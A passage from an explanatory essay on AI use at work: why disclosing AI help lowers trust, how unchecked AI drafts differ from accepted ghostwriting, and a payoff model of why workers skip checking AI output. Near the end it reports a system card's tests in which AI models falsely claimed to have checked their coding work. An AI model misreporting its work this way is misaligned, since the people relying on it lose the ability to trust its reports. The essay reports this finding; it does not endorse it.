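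The Microsoft result has two weaknesses. The disclosure was one sentence in the message describing each code change, and the researchers didn't test whether each reviewer had noticed it. Some clearly had, since 28 of the 238 written comments on AI-labelled code mentioned AI, compared with 7 of 236 on the rest. Every reviewer also saw both labels, so some may have guessed the purpose of the study and evened out their scores. But they also saw both job titles and still favoured senior authors.

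A subtler problem is that the code without AI carried the label "No AI was used in generating the code," whereas most other experiments compare disclosure with saying nothing about AI. If reviewers didn't believe that label because almost everyone at their company uses AI, the two labels would have meant much the same to them.

In *The transparency dilemma*, evaluators who liked technology and thought AI was accurate lost less trust, but they still lost some. This is evidence against the penalty being a passing stage. The disagreement may be due to the task. An engineer reviewing code can see whether it works and knows from experience how much is left for a person to do, whereas a student can't see how carefully anyone read their graded essay, and may feel owed a professor's attention.

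*Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*, a paper on research at the University of Kent, supports this explanation. People who used AI for personal messages came across as less caring, less authentic, less trustworthy and lazier, even when they finished the message themselves, gave good reasons and were honest about using AI. Using it to write code or organise a schedule attracted far less criticism. The warehouse director had ChatGPT draft a letter firing someone, which is one of the tasks most likely to attract criticism.

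### Strangers and colleagues

Most of these experiments use vignettes, short descriptions of imaginary people. A vignette isolates the effect of AI by keeping everything else the same, but it also makes AI use one of the few things the participant knows about the person. A manager who has worked with someone for five years knows much more, and one note about ChatGPT is unlikely to outweigh that. Jessica Reif told Dolan that the penalty might be weaker in an existing relationship, and that her experiments can't show what happens when someone with a long reputation for hard work starts using AI. The penalty probably matters most for job applicants, new employees and consultants with new clients.

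Ratings of an imaginary colleague may also be a poor guide to how people treat a real one, because raters give up nothing by calling someone lazy. Niszczota and Grützner (2026), in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, therefore let people punish real AI users at their own expense. They first paid participants to count small pictures in a grid, with a £1 bonus for five correct counts. Participants could press a button to get the correct answer from an AI system. A separate group of 491 people in the UK then received 40p each and could spend part of it to reduce those bonuses. Each penny spent cut a bonus by 5p, and the spender gained nothing.

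On average, they destroyed 36 per cent of the bonus of people who had used AI for all five counts. Some players in games like this destroy money for no obvious reason, so AI use doesn't account for the whole 36 per cent. But the destruction rose steadily with the number of AI answers, which general spite wouldn't explain. The amounts were tiny, and the punishers were anonymous and would never meet their targets, unlike an office worker who snubs a colleague for using AI.

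The same experiment suggests that people don't entirely believe what others say about their AI use. Some participants reported their own use, while others knew that theirs would be visible. People who reported using no AI lost more money than people whose screens showed that they had used none. But those who admitted heavy use lost less than those whose heavy use was visible, perhaps because others were more lenient toward them for being honest.

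Evidence from real workplaces is thinner and comes from what people say about their colleagues. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) analysed comments from nearly 1,000 workers. About 19 per cent of them described AI work that a sender had not reviewed or edited, which left the recipient to verify claims, cut unnecessary text or redo the task. When senders didn't explain how they had handled AI output, some recipients searched it for signs of human attention and lost trust when they found none. One wrote, "I'll be on guard for any future work from that person". These workers objected to the lack of review rather than to AI itself, whereas participants in the vignette experiments marked people down just for using AI.

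None of these studies followed real employees to find out whether those who disclosed AI use later received worse appraisals, smaller raises or fewer promotions. Such a study would be the best test of whether the fear is justified, but it would be difficult to run because employees choose whether to disclose, and those who feel secure in their jobs may be the most open.

### Are the observers being unfair?

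Some of the penalty is reasonable. Good code is weaker evidence of its author's skill if AI wrote part of it. A reviewer can therefore think just as highly of the code and still be less sure about the author, which is roughly what happened in the experiment by Acar and colleagues. But this can't explain the whole penalty. Reviewers credited women who used AI with 35 per cent of the work and men with 40 per cent, although the code was identical. The difference in competence ratings remained after the researchers allowed for this difference in credit.

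The inference about effort is often correct too. Pressing a button takes less effort than counting pictures, and people who save time are often trying to save effort. But observers also treat low effort as a fault. *A Costly Co-Pilot?* reports four studies in three countries, with 1,219 participants in all, in which people judged AI users to have worse moral character, and it attributes the effect to perceived effort. In Niszczota and Grützner's experiment, participants paid to punish those who used AI, even though everyone they judged had a perfect score, the researchers had supplied the AI, and using it broke no rule. Few employers would call it a fault to reach the right answer in less time, and many now ask their staff to do so.

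A recipient has better grounds for worrying that nobody checked the work, since many employees in the Melbourne survey admitted to skipping that step. A manager who knows only that AI wrote a report is right to read it more carefully. We can't tell from the experiments how much of the penalty comes from this worry, because researchers mostly asked participants about laziness, competence and trust, and seldom about errors. Someone who marks an AI user down for laziness may mean that the user avoided writing the report or avoided checking it.

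If observers object only to unchecked work, people who check their AI output could avoid being judged by showing that they checked it. But if observers object to AI use itself, careful users lose as much by disclosing it as careless ones do, so they have good reason to keep quiet.

### Does it help to say that a person checked?

A general assurance that a human reviewed the AI's output does not remove the penalty. Schilke and Reimann found that trust still fell when participants were told this. The assurance may make the loss a little smaller, but it clearly doesn't restore the trust that not mentioning the AI would have kept.

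One likely reason is that someone who only skimmed the text for tone can write "reviewed by a human" as easily as someone who opened every source, and both would be telling the truth in some sense. Deloitte told the Australian government that its staff had reviewed the output that contained the invented books. People in the money-burning experiment seem to have doubted claims of "no AI", and recipients who doubt that claim have just as much reason to doubt a claim of "reviewed".

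Admitting that AI output is unchecked is honest, but it can annoy recipients even more, because it shows them that the sender saved time by leaving the checking to them. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, 14 workers complained about colleagues who attach a warning to AI output instead of checking it. One said it was "as if they're subcontracting the work to ME".

Disclosure is better received when readers already suspect AI use. In an experiment reported in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026), readers who saw research abstracts without a disclosure speculated about whether AI had written them. A disclosure ended the speculation and made the abstract seem more trustworthy. Readers rated abstracts written by a person and edited by AI highest for clarity, and those written entirely by AI lowest for quality and trust. Similarly, the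 AI reviewers tested in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) didn't mark down papers for AI assistance, but all of them did when AI had done all the work. In journalism, *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) found that whether a disclosure on a news article lowered readers' trust depended on how much detail it gave.

These results are hard to reconcile with Schilke and Reimann's finding that disclosure lowers trust even when people already know about the AI. Part of the conflict may come from what readers assume when there is no disclosure. Some readers now suspect AI when an abstract has no disclosure, so a statement that a person wrote it and AI only edited it tells them that AI did less than they suspected. In most of the workplace experiments, people seem to have assumed that a person did the work unless told otherwise, so the same statement would reveal more AI use than they expected.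 As more readers assume that AI helped with everything, staying silent should protect people less.

Describing exactly what was checked might work better than a general assurance. For example, the analyst with the supplier contract could tell her manager that she checked every clause of the AI's summary and corrected two dates. This is harder to fake than "human reviewed", because her manager can ask which dates or open the contract. None of the experiments described here compared such an account with a vague assurance or with silence, so it is unclear whether it would restore the trust people lose by disclosing AI use.

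## How does it differ from accepted ghostwriting?

In accepted ghostwriting, someone who understands the text wrote it, and the person who signs it has normally read it. Neither is true when a person sends unchecked AI output. A checked AI draft is much closer to ordinary ghostwriting, and for some documents, not disclosing the use of AI is easy to defend.

### The case for saying nothing

People have long put their names to words that others wrote. Politicians give speeches by speechwriters, executives sign letters their staff drafted, and celebrities publish memoirs that professional writers wrote from interviews. In the United States, judges' clerks, often recent law graduates, draft many judicial opinions. *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023) lists common reasons for ghostwriting: the named person lacks the time or skill to write, or a famous name is needed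 to sell the book.

The defence of ghostwriting is that a person who signs a text claims to mean it and takes responsibility for it, but doesn't claim to have written it. If a minister promises a tax cut, the promise binds the minister, whoever wrote it. On this view, people who could never afford a speechwriter can use a chatbot as a cheap substitute, and they don't owe anyone an explanation of how the text was written.

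Loi (2026), in *The Journal of Prompt Engineered (Moral) Philosophy*, argues that readers need to know how an ethics paper was produced to judge it, whether ethics consists only of finding good arguments or also requires the thinker's own engagement, a question on which philosophers disagree. Loi therefore rejects, for ethics research, a philosophical version of the argument. It holds that a sound argument is sound whoever or whatever produced it, so readers should ignore its origin. Loi's objection has little force for most office documents. A manager who asks for a summary of a supplier contract wants the right cancellation date and doesn't need to know how the analyst engaged with the contract.

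But "evaluate the output" only works if someone does evaluate it. When an analyst sends an unchecked summary without a note, often nobody does.

Hosseini et al. (2025), in *Disclosing generative AI use for writing assistance should be voluntary*, argue that compulsory disclosure of AI help with writing is unnecessary and counterproductive, although they previously supported it. Their argument covers only writing assistance, so it doesn't excuse a researcher who lets AI choose the sources and never opens them.

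### Lawyers who write for people without a lawyer

Americans who represent themselves in court sometimes pay a lawyer just to draft their papers, which they then file as their own. Lawyers have argued for decades about whether the court should know. In 1978 the American Bar Association, the main national body for US lawyers, called "extensive undisclosed participation by a lawyer" improper (quoted in the Tennessee Board of Professional Responsibility's *2007-F-153*, 2007). The client had to disclose that a lawyer had helped, but did not have to name the lawyer.

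The American Bar Association reversed its position in 2007. Its *Undisclosed Legal Assistance to Pro Se Litigants* allows lawyers to draft court papers for self-represented people without telling the court, unless a local law or rule requires disclosure. The main objection was that courts read these papers more leniently, so a hidden lawyer could get a client leniency meant for people without legal help. The New York City Bar had raised this in 1987 and proposed marking the papers "Prepared by Counsel", according to New York Legal Ethics' *Ethics of Ghost Lawyering*. The American Bar Association answered that good legal help is obvious from the papers, so the court has no reason to be lenient, and that bad help gives the client no unfair advantage.

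Many courts and state bodies disagreed. Slomowitz (2014) wrote that courts that acknowledge the practice "take a dim view" of it. Colorado required the lawyer's name and registration number on the papers, while the North Carolina State Bar lets lawyers leave their help undisclosed unless a law or court order requires disclosure. *Ghostwriting Controversy* describes a compromise in which the lawyer need not sign the document but must write "Prepared with the assistance of counsel" on it.

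The American Bar Association's answer works much less well for AI. Bad legal drafting by a person usually looks bad, but a chatbot can write a polished argument around a case that doesn't exist. A judge may conclude from the fluent writing that somebody competent prepared the papers. An unchecked AI draft can therefore gain the unfair advantage that the association thought bad help could not provide.

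Legal ghostwriting does resemble AI use in one respect. The association held that the rules making lawyers responsible for court papers apply only to a lawyer who signs them, so the client alone answers to the court. But the hidden lawyer still has to follow the profession's other rules of conduct and can face discipline for breaking them.

### Medical papers and student essays

People condemn medical ghostwriting most when a drug company pays a writer to draft an article about its product and an academic doctor who did little of the work signs it. Readers believe an independent expert has weighed the evidence, but the company has chosen how to present it.

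The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, has a definition of authorship that excludes such a doctor. Under ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, an author must meet all four of these conditions:

- contribute substantially to the idea or design of the work, or to collecting, analysing or interpreting its data;
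- draft the work or review it critically for important intellectual content;
- approve the final version;
- agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work, so that somebody investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy or integrity.

An author doesn't have to write the first draft, because critical review also meets the second condition for authorship. A researcher who ran a trial can hire a professional to write it up, as long as the paper acknowledges the writer. AMWA's *ICMJE Authorship Guidelines and Acknowledging Non-author Contributions*, from a medical writers' association, also calls for acknowledging contributors who don't qualify as authors. Researchers break the rules when they hide the writer or put their names to work they didn't do.

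A researcher can review an AI draft critically by comparing it with the trial data. Someone who submits the draft unread fails this second condition, but can still meet the third and fourth by approving the final version and agreeing to be accountable for it. The second condition therefore matters most for checking. ICMJE also tells authors to review and edit AI output carefully and to acknowledge AI help with writing, so an author who doesn't disclose that help breaks the rules of medical publishing even after checking every line.

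Bought student essays are wrong for a different reason. A teacher sets an essay to find out what the student knows and can do, but a bought essay shows what somebody else can do, even if it has no errors and the student has read it closely and agrees with all of it. For the same reason, checking an AI essay doesn't make it acceptable for a student to pass it off as unaided work. The same applies to a writing test in a job application.

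### Four tests

Four questions separate the accepted practices from the condemned ones.

| | Does the audience expect a hidden writer? | Is the text used to judge the named person's ability? | Has the named person read and adopted it? | Is the hidden writer competent and answerable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Political speech** | Usually | Partly | Yes | Yes, to the politician |
| **Judicial opinion** | Lawyers do | Rarely | The judge should have | Yes, to the judge |
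| **Court papers for a self-represented person** | Courts disagree | No | Usually, but may not follow the law in it | Yes, to the client and the profession |
| **Medical paper written for a drug company** | No | Partly | Sometimes barely | Competent, but answers to the company |
| **Bought essay** | No | Yes | Perhaps | Not to the teacher |
| **Checked AI draft** | Depends on the setting | Depends on the setting | Yes | No, but the user has checked the work and can answer for it |
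| **Unchecked AI draft** | Depends on the setting | Depends on the setting | No | No, and nobody has made up for it |

A practice can be acceptable even if the answer to one question counts against it. Voters judge politicians partly by their speeches, but most know that politicians use speechwriters and can allow for that. Similarly, an AI-assisted essay doesn't deceive a teacher who told students to use AI.

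Readers also look for more than ability in a text. A condolence letter, for example, is supposed to show that the sender cared enough to write it. If an assistant or a chatbot wrote it, the recipient may feel cheated even if the letter is accurate.

### Do people treat AI as a ghostwriter?

In July 2022, before ChatGPT became widely known, Draxler and colleagues studied this using GPT-3, an older language model. They had 30 people each produce four postcards from an imaginary trip to New York and post them on a blog-style website. Each person wrote one postcard themselves, edited an AI draft for another, chose between three AI versions for a third, and accepted the AI's text as it was for the fourth. When asked whether each text should belong to them or to the AI, people tended to favour the AI for the three postcards it had helped produce. But when they filled in the author's name, only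 six or seven of the 30 mentioned AI on each of those postcards.

The researchers called this gap between private feeling and public credit the "AI ghostwriter effect". Seventeen of the 30 thought labelling AI text shouldn't be mandatory. One thought it was fine not to label it "as long as the person using the AI reviews the text", which is close to the accepted arrangement between a politician and a speechwriter.

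In December 2022, researchers gave 96 people two ready-made postcards each. They said one was written by AI and the other by a human ghostwriter called Sasha, though GPT-3 had written both. Participants felt slightly more ownership of the supposed AI text than of Sasha's. When participants then chose the authors from a menu, 71 credited the AI and 79 credited Sasha.

Draxler and colleagues concluded that people credit AI less than a human helper, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. They report a test statistic of 31.92 for the difference, which would practically rule out chance. They describe using McNemar's test, which compares how many people credited only the human helper with how many credited only the AI. With totals of 71 and 79, the statistic can't be above 8 and could be as low as 1.5, which chance would easily explain. The evidence is stronger that many people don't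 credit the writer, whether it is a machine or a person.

At most 23 per cent of participants credited the AI when they had to type in an author, compared with 74 per cent when they could choose it from a menu. The menu probably explains much of that rise, although the two studies also differed in other ways. If so, some people don't mention AI simply because they have no obvious place to do so. Both studies are early, and writing a postcard from an imaginary holiday is very different from writing a report that a client will rely on.

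*Which Contributions Deserve Credit?* (He, Houde and Weisz, 2025) also found that participants gave AI less credit than a human partner for equivalent contributions, even though they thought it important to disclose AI involvement.

Other follow-ups suggest that feeling ownership of a text is a poor guide to whether disclosure is needed. According to *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025), people who wrote longer instructions felt more ownership of the resulting stories. But someone can write a page of careful instructions and never check the answer. Treuillier and Lalanne (2026), in *When AI Blurs the Boundaries of Contribution*, analysed an existing collection of texts written with AI. Heavy users tended to misjudge how much of the authorship was theirs, while lighter users judged it more accurately, so the people with the most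 AI use to disclose may be the least able to estimate it.

### Do readers know the convention?

Ghostwriting deceives few people when everyone knows about it, but readers and writers have not yet agreed on a convention for AI. Fang, Wen and Lee (2026), in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, asked 727 US adults to imagine either reading or writing a document made with AI. Each person saw one description and said whether disclosure was necessary. The documents ranged from cover letters to software tutorials and science fiction, and AI use was never against the rules.

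The researchers also varied how the writer had used AI. In the baseline case, the writer had no clear plan and let AI take the lead. People who imagined themselves as writers in this case had 79.7 per cent lower odds of calling disclosure necessary than people who imagined themselves as readers. Odds are not percentages of people, so if 80 per cent of readers wanted disclosure here, about 45 per cent of otherwise similar writers would.

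The gap almost disappeared when the writer had a clear plan and steered the AI towards it. Readers' odds of wanting disclosure fell by about 71 per cent, while writers' odds rose by about 36 per cent, so the researchers say steering affects the two groups in opposite ways. But they didn't test the writers' rise separately, and a rough calculation from their published figures suggests that chance could easily explain it. The safer conclusion is that steering matters a lot to readers and may not matter to writers at all.

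Readers' views on AI fit the older conventions of ghostwriting. A speechwriter finds words for a policy the politician already has, and readers seem willing to let AI do the same. When the writer starts with no plan, AI supplies the ideas as well as the words, and the reader may not be getting the named person's thoughts. Readers' odds of wanting disclosure also more than doubled when the writer used much of the AI text with few or no changes, but the writer's effort made no clear difference.

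Fang and colleagues found no significant difference between documents meant for evaluation, such as cover letters, and those meant for learning or entertainment. This is some evidence against the idea that silence is worse when the text is used to judge its author, but the estimate is imprecise. The odds for entertainment could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth lower than those for evaluation to twice as high. Participants also knew that AI use was not against the rules, so some may have assumed that the recruiter wasn't testing unaided writing. Even if most people saw no difference, a recruiter who wanted to find out how well an applicant writes would still have been misled.

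The Use.AI survey, whose sampling method is undisclosed, is weaker evidence of a gap between readers and writers. The Next Web reports that 46 per cent would not reveal AI's role in work under their own name, while 54 per cent said others should disclose it. These could be entirely different people, since the figures add up to 100, so they don't establish the contradiction that the article claims.

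In the same survey, 71 per cent said that taking responsibility for accuracy was enough to claim authorship. People defend ghostwriting with the same argument, but someone can take responsibility for a text's accuracy without having checked it.

Conventions may settle in some settings as AI use becomes ordinary. *What Shapes Writers' Decisions to Disclose AI Use?* (Fang and Lee, 2025) notes that the standards for crediting helpers are already less clear in informal settings. But a convention about who writes a text doesn't settle whether someone should check it. People who know that a president has speechwriters still expect the president to have read the speech. A manager may come to assume that AI drafts every summary and still expect the analyst to have compared it with the contract. Fang and colleagues didn't tell participants whether the writer had checked the text, so their results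 can't show how much of readers' wish for disclosure comes from worry about errors.

### Who can answer for the text?

Adopting a text takes more than approving it. In *When disclosure rules are not enough*, Mirończuk (2026) argues that researchers need "authorial warrant" for their claims, which means being able to understand, justify and defend them. They don't have to be able to produce the work from scratch, and they need warrant only for their own part of it. Similarly, a politician who has adopted a speech can defend it in an interview, and an analyst who has checked an AI summary can point to the clause that supports the cancellation date.

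How much checking is needed depends on what the AI did. Mirończuk separates routine delegation, such as formatting or language editing, from cognitive delegation, in which AI output becomes a basis for deciding what to claim or which sources to trust. A researcher who asks AI for a list of possible references and then assesses each one has delegated a routine task. A researcher who accepts the AI's choice of which references matter has delegated part of the scholarly judgement. That can still be legitimate, but the researcher must evaluate the choice and be able to justify it. Mirończuk offers this as a conceptual argument, not a finding about how researchers behave.

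Consulting reports are often a kind of ghostwriting too, since junior staff draft them and the firm puts its name on them. Clients generally know this and don't mind. A junior consultant who completes footnotes by hand normally has to look up the books, so someone at the firm knows the books exist even if the partner never reads the footnotes. In Deloitte's Australian welfare report, AI did part of that work, which removed this safeguard.

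A human ghostwriter provides some protection even when the named person is careless. A judge who signs a clerk's draft after a quick read is relying on someone who knows the case, can explain the draft and could be fired for inventing a precedent. A lawyer who reads a chatbot's draft just as quickly has no such person to rely on.

Human ghostwriters also make mistakes, and some invent things. Mirończuk describes a 2023 experiment by Niszczota and Conway in which 402 Americans expected research to be less accurate when a scientist delegated part of it to a language model instead of a PhD student. The participants weren't told whether anyone had verified the work. Language models have improved greatly since then, and on many tasks a current one may well make fewer errors than a tired student. If accuracy were all that mattered, the case for treating AI differently from a human ghostwriter would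 be getting weaker.

Better accuracy doesn't make an AI system answerable, however. A chatbot can generate a reason for choosing a source, but it can't be disciplined or take the blame. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* excludes chatbots from authorship because they can't be responsible for the work. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) argues that people should identify which judgements in AI-assisted work need a clear human owner. In the contract summary, one of those judgements is which date counts as the cancellation deadline. If the analyst never opened the contract and her manager asks why she gave that date, she can only tell him that it was in the summary.

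## When does it pay a worker to skip the check?

A worker benefits from skipping the check when the time and effort of checking outweigh what the worker expects to gain from catching errors. This can be true even when the errors do the employer great harm, because the worker does the checking but suffers only part of the loss. This explains fairly well why people don't check whether a long argument is sound, but it doesn't explain well why a lawyer doesn't look up whether a case exists, since that often takes a single search.

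### A model of the choice

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this choice mathematically. A worker with one task can do it by hand, give it to AI and pass on the result, or give it to AI and check the result. If the check finds an error, the worker redoes the task by hand. The worker chooses the option with the highest payoff, which is the gain if the work is right, minus the loss if it is wrong, minus the effort. The institution gets its own payoff from the same work but doesn't control which option the worker chooses.

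Under the model's default values, which are in arbitrary units, the institution has more to gain and lose than the worker does. The model also counts only part of the worker's effort as a loss to the institution.

| | Worker | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| Gain if the work is right (G) | 8 | 14 |
| Loss if the work is wrong (L) | 6 | 12 |
| Share of the effort counted as a cost | All | 30% |

By hand, the worker gets the task right with probability p = 0.75. The AI system gets it right with probability q = 0.65 and costs nothing to run. Doing the task by hand costs C = 5 × (1 − β), where β (beta) is the worker's efficiency, so faster workers have lower costs. The worker's payoffs from the first two options are:

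- **By hand:** G × p − L × (1 − p) − C
- **AI, unchecked:** G × q − L × (1 − q)

A worker who checks chooses an amount of effort s, from 0 to 1, which reduces their payoff by s. If there is an error, the worker's chance of finding it is D = 1 − 1/(1 + 2αs), where α (alpha) is their skill at finding errors. At full effort, a worker with an alpha of 0.5 finds half of the AI's errors, and one with an alpha of 0.1 finds a sixth. Workers find the most errors in the first minutes of checking and fewer in each further minute.

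### A worked example

Take a worker whose efficiency is 0.5, so that doing the task by hand costs 5 × 0.5 = 2.5.

A worker who does the task by hand gets 8 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 − 2.5 = 2.0. The institution gets 14 × 0.75 − 12 × 0.25 − 0.3 × 2.5 = 6.75.

With unchecked AI, the worker gets 8 × 0.65 − 6 × 0.35 = 3.1, and the institution gets 14 × 0.65 − 12 × 0.35 = 4.9. The work is now wrong 35 per cent of the time instead of 25, which leaves the institution much worse off, but the worker is better off because they have saved all the effort.

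The value of checking depends on how much the worker gains by catching an error. Turning a failure into a success is worth 14 to the worker, who gains 8 and avoids losing 6. Redoing the task succeeds three times in four, so the expected benefit is 10.5, or 8 after subtracting the 2.5 it takes to redo the task. Since the AI output is wrong 35 per cent of the time, checking adds 0.35 × 8 × D − s, or 2.8D − s, to the worker's payoff.

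The first bit of effort is the most productive. It raises D by 2α per unit of effort, so the worker gains 5.6α per unit and gives up 1. Checking is therefore worth doing only if 5.6α is greater than 1, which means α must be above about 0.18.

A worker with an alpha of 0.5 does check. The payoff is highest when (1 + s)² = 2.8, which gives an effort of about 0.67. (This figure comes from the paper's detection function, because the paper's formula for effort doesn't match that function.) The worker then finds about 40 per cent of the AI's errors, and the chance that the finished work is right is 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.40 × 0.75, or about 76 per cent. The average effort of checking and redoing is 0.67 + 0.35 × 0.40 × 2.5, or about 1.0.

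| | Chance the work is right | Worker's payoff | Institution's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 75% | 2.0 | 6.75 |
| AI, unchecked | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| AI, checked (alpha 0.5) | 76% | 3.55 | 7.3 |

The worker and the institution are both better off when the worker uses AI and checks its output than when the worker does the job manually, but the finished work is hardly more accurate. About three quarters of the institution's gain comes from the worker's lower effort.

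A worker with an alpha between 0.18 and about 0.37 checks the output, but finds so few errors that the institution would still prefer the task done by hand. Even the worker with an alpha of 0.5 checks less than the institution would like. Going from an effort of 0.67 to full effort would leave this worker only 0.05 worse off and the institution 0.54 better off, so a small reward for checking could make a large difference.

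### Sudden switches and better AI

Two nearly identical workers can produce work of very different value. At an efficiency of 0.72, the effort of doing the task by hand exactly offsets the worker's 1.4 gain from better accuracy, so working by hand and passing on unchecked AI output both give the worker a payoff of 3.1. Suppose two weak checkers, each with an alpha of 0.1, fall on either side of that threshold. The institution gets about 7.1 from the slightly faster one, who works by hand, but 4.9 from the slightly slower one, who passes on unchecked AI output.

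The jump happens because, in the model, a worker who gains from delegating half of the work gains twice as much from delegating all of it, so nobody delegates only part of it. When Huang and colleagues added a cost that grew faster than the amount delegated, some workers did delegate only part of the work. This smoothed the jump but did not remove the harm to the institution. Other changes are gradual even without that added cost. In the worked example, checking effort rises slowly from zero once alpha passes 0.18.

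The institution can also be worse off when a worker gets better at checking. A fast worker with an efficiency of 0.8 does the task by hand until alpha reaches about 0.35, then switches to checked AI. At that point the institution's payoff drops from 7.2 to 7.0, because the worker checks well enough to make AI worthwhile for them but not well enough to match their manual work.

As AI improves, weak checkers have less reason to check, because there are fewer errors to find. In the worked example, if the AI's success rate rises from 65 to 70 per cent, the minimum alpha at which checking is worthwhile rises from 0.18 to 0.21. A worker with an alpha of 0.2 then stops checking. The institution still gains, because that worker was finding very few errors and the AI now makes fewer.

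The harm comes from people who had been doing the work themselves. If the fast worker's alpha is only 0.1, the worker gets 3.5 by working by hand. The better AI raises the payoff from unchecked delegation from 3.1 to 3.8, so the worker switches, and the institution's payoff falls from 7.2 to 6.2. This loss would disappear if the AI's success rate reached about 74 per cent, just under the worker's own 75. The warning therefore applies to tasks that AI does somewhat worse than the person, but AI now does many tasks better.

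### What the model leaves out

Huang and colleagues chose these values to make the thresholds visible, and they say the model doesn't estimate the size of any effect in a real workplace. The model shows that a sensible, well-informed worker could skip the check, but not that people skip it for this reason. It has one worker and one task, and it leaves out later review by colleagues and gradual loss of skill. The worker's loss of 6 includes the chance that someone traces an error to its author, which the model doesn't represent separately.

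The model doesn't include disclosure. The worker's payoff is the same whether or not the recipient knows the worker used AI, so the model can explain why people don't check AI output but not why they don't disclose that they used it.

### How long does checking take?

Few studies have compared the time it takes to check AI output with the time it takes to do the work. Huang and colleagues did so using existing data on clinicians who read X-rays with and without AI. They estimate that one clinician took 62 per cent as long to check the AI's diagnosis as to make a diagnosis alone, which would be a modest saving of time.

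Even this estimate is shaky, because AI saved time only after an adjustment. The clinician's recorded time was longer with AI than without it, but the researchers subtracted part of the recorded time to allow for entering results and using the software.

The estimate of how well the clinician checked is even weaker. It comes from only 38 cases. The published percentages correspond to 17 fully correct diagnoses by the clinician alone, 14 by AI alone and 15 by the clinician with AI. The researchers conclude that the clinician detected 9 per cent of the AI's errors, but that figure depends on a difference of one case. They also left out cases in which the clinician replaced a correct AI answer with a wrong one, because they assumed in their model that this never happens.

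In law, the cost of checking that a case exists depends heavily on access to databases. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) notes that commercial legal databases can charge up to $100 for a query, while the free American alternatives are incomplete. The check can therefore be expensive for an American without a subscription. In Canada, almost all recent judgments are in one free database, CanLII, and a tribunal there said that finding out whether a case exists takes only "a simple search".

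AI has also given workers more to check. Liu and colleagues found that newer versions of ChatGPT put more citations in each legal document and chose more obscure cases. The median case cited by GPT-3.5 had been cited more than 500 times in other decisions, while the median for GPT-4o was as low as 105. Lawyers may recognise a famous case at once, so obscure cases leave them more to look up.

AI can do some of the checking. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real court briefs and gave GPT-5 search tools to find them. It found 84 per cent of the errors, taking about 15 steps per excerpt, though a typical excerpt had only two citations. But only 41 per cent of the passages it flagged contained a planted error, so a person would have had to look into many false alarms. Claude Code, a coding assistant running Claude Opus 4.8, was correct in 76 per cent of its flags but found only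 63 per cent of the errors. Half of the excerpts contained planted errors, and in a document with fewer errors, a larger share of the flags would be false.

### Time pressure and trust in AI

Lawyers who have filed invented cases often say they were short of time, and Liu and colleagues cite three examples. This is weak evidence that time pressure was the cause, because a lawyer explaining a mistake to a judge has good reason to choose a sympathetic excuse. The lawyers may well have been busy, but that alone doesn't explain why they skipped the check, since many busy lawyers did check.

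A time limit could have this effect in the model. Suppose the fast worker with an alpha of 0.1 has only 0.6 units of time. Doing the task by hand takes 1.0 units, so it is no longer possible, and this worker is too poor a checker for checking to be worthwhile. The worker passes on unchecked output, and the institution's payoff falls from 7.2 to 4.9, even though the worker is as skilled and honest as before.

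Too much trust in AI also leads workers to skip the check. If this worker has enough time but believes the AI is right 70 per cent of the time when the true figure is 65, they expect a payoff of 3.8 from unchecked delegation. The actual payoff is 3.1, less than the 3.5 from working by hand. Here the worker loses as well as the institution, so accurate information about the AI would help both. It would not help the worker in the first example, who already knew how often the AI was wrong and skipped the check because skipping it had the higher payoff.

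Real people do seem to over-trust AI. Huang and colleagues cite research in which people relied more on AI advice when tasks were harder, even where the AI was less accurate. Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026) report in *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* that lawyers in the early court cases said they hadn't known AI could invent cases, or had thought of it as something like Westlaw, a commercial database of real ones. But this is also a convenient excuse, and it has become less believable since professional bodies began issuing warnings.

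A familiar name may also encourage people to trust AI output. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a US federal court dealt with filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from Westlaw's own AI tool without confirming them. An earlier evaluation that Demir cites found that commercial legal research tools gave false or misleading answers to between 17 and 33 per cent of queries, though the makers of some of these tools had advertised them as free of hallucinations.

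Restrepo and colleagues argue that a run of correct output is dangerous because it builds trust just before a fabrication. In their calculation, a drastically simplified language model, with numbers chosen to represent facts, sound law and falsehoods, switches to a falsehood after six correct steps. They acknowledge the simplification, and the result doesn't show that real systems fail in this pattern.

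The warning about spot checks does not depend on the calculation. If two of the thirty citations in a brief are false and a lawyer checks five at random, there is a 69 per cent chance that all five are real. The lawyer may then feel more confident than before about the other twenty-five, which include both false ones.

People may also trust an AI system's report that it has checked something. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests for misleading statements at the end of coding tasks, including false claims of having checked the work. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol made such statements four times as often as the newer GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had selected tasks likely to produce them, so the rates in ordinary use should be lower.

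### How often do current systems invent things?

Newer language models sometimes invent more citations than older ones. Liu and colleagues gave eight generations of ChatGPT the same 92 requests for legal documents and checked more than 8,000 case citations. GPT-3.5 fabricated about 25 per cent of its citations. The figure dropped to 1.23 per cent for a version of GPT-4o released in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57 per cent for GPT-5.1 in late 2025.

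The researchers counted a citation as fabricated only if the case didn't exist or its name didn't match the reference, so the rate excludes real cases cited for the wrong point. But they modelled their requests on filings in which AI had already invented cases, so the rate for ordinary legal work may be lower. GPT-5.1 is also a year old.

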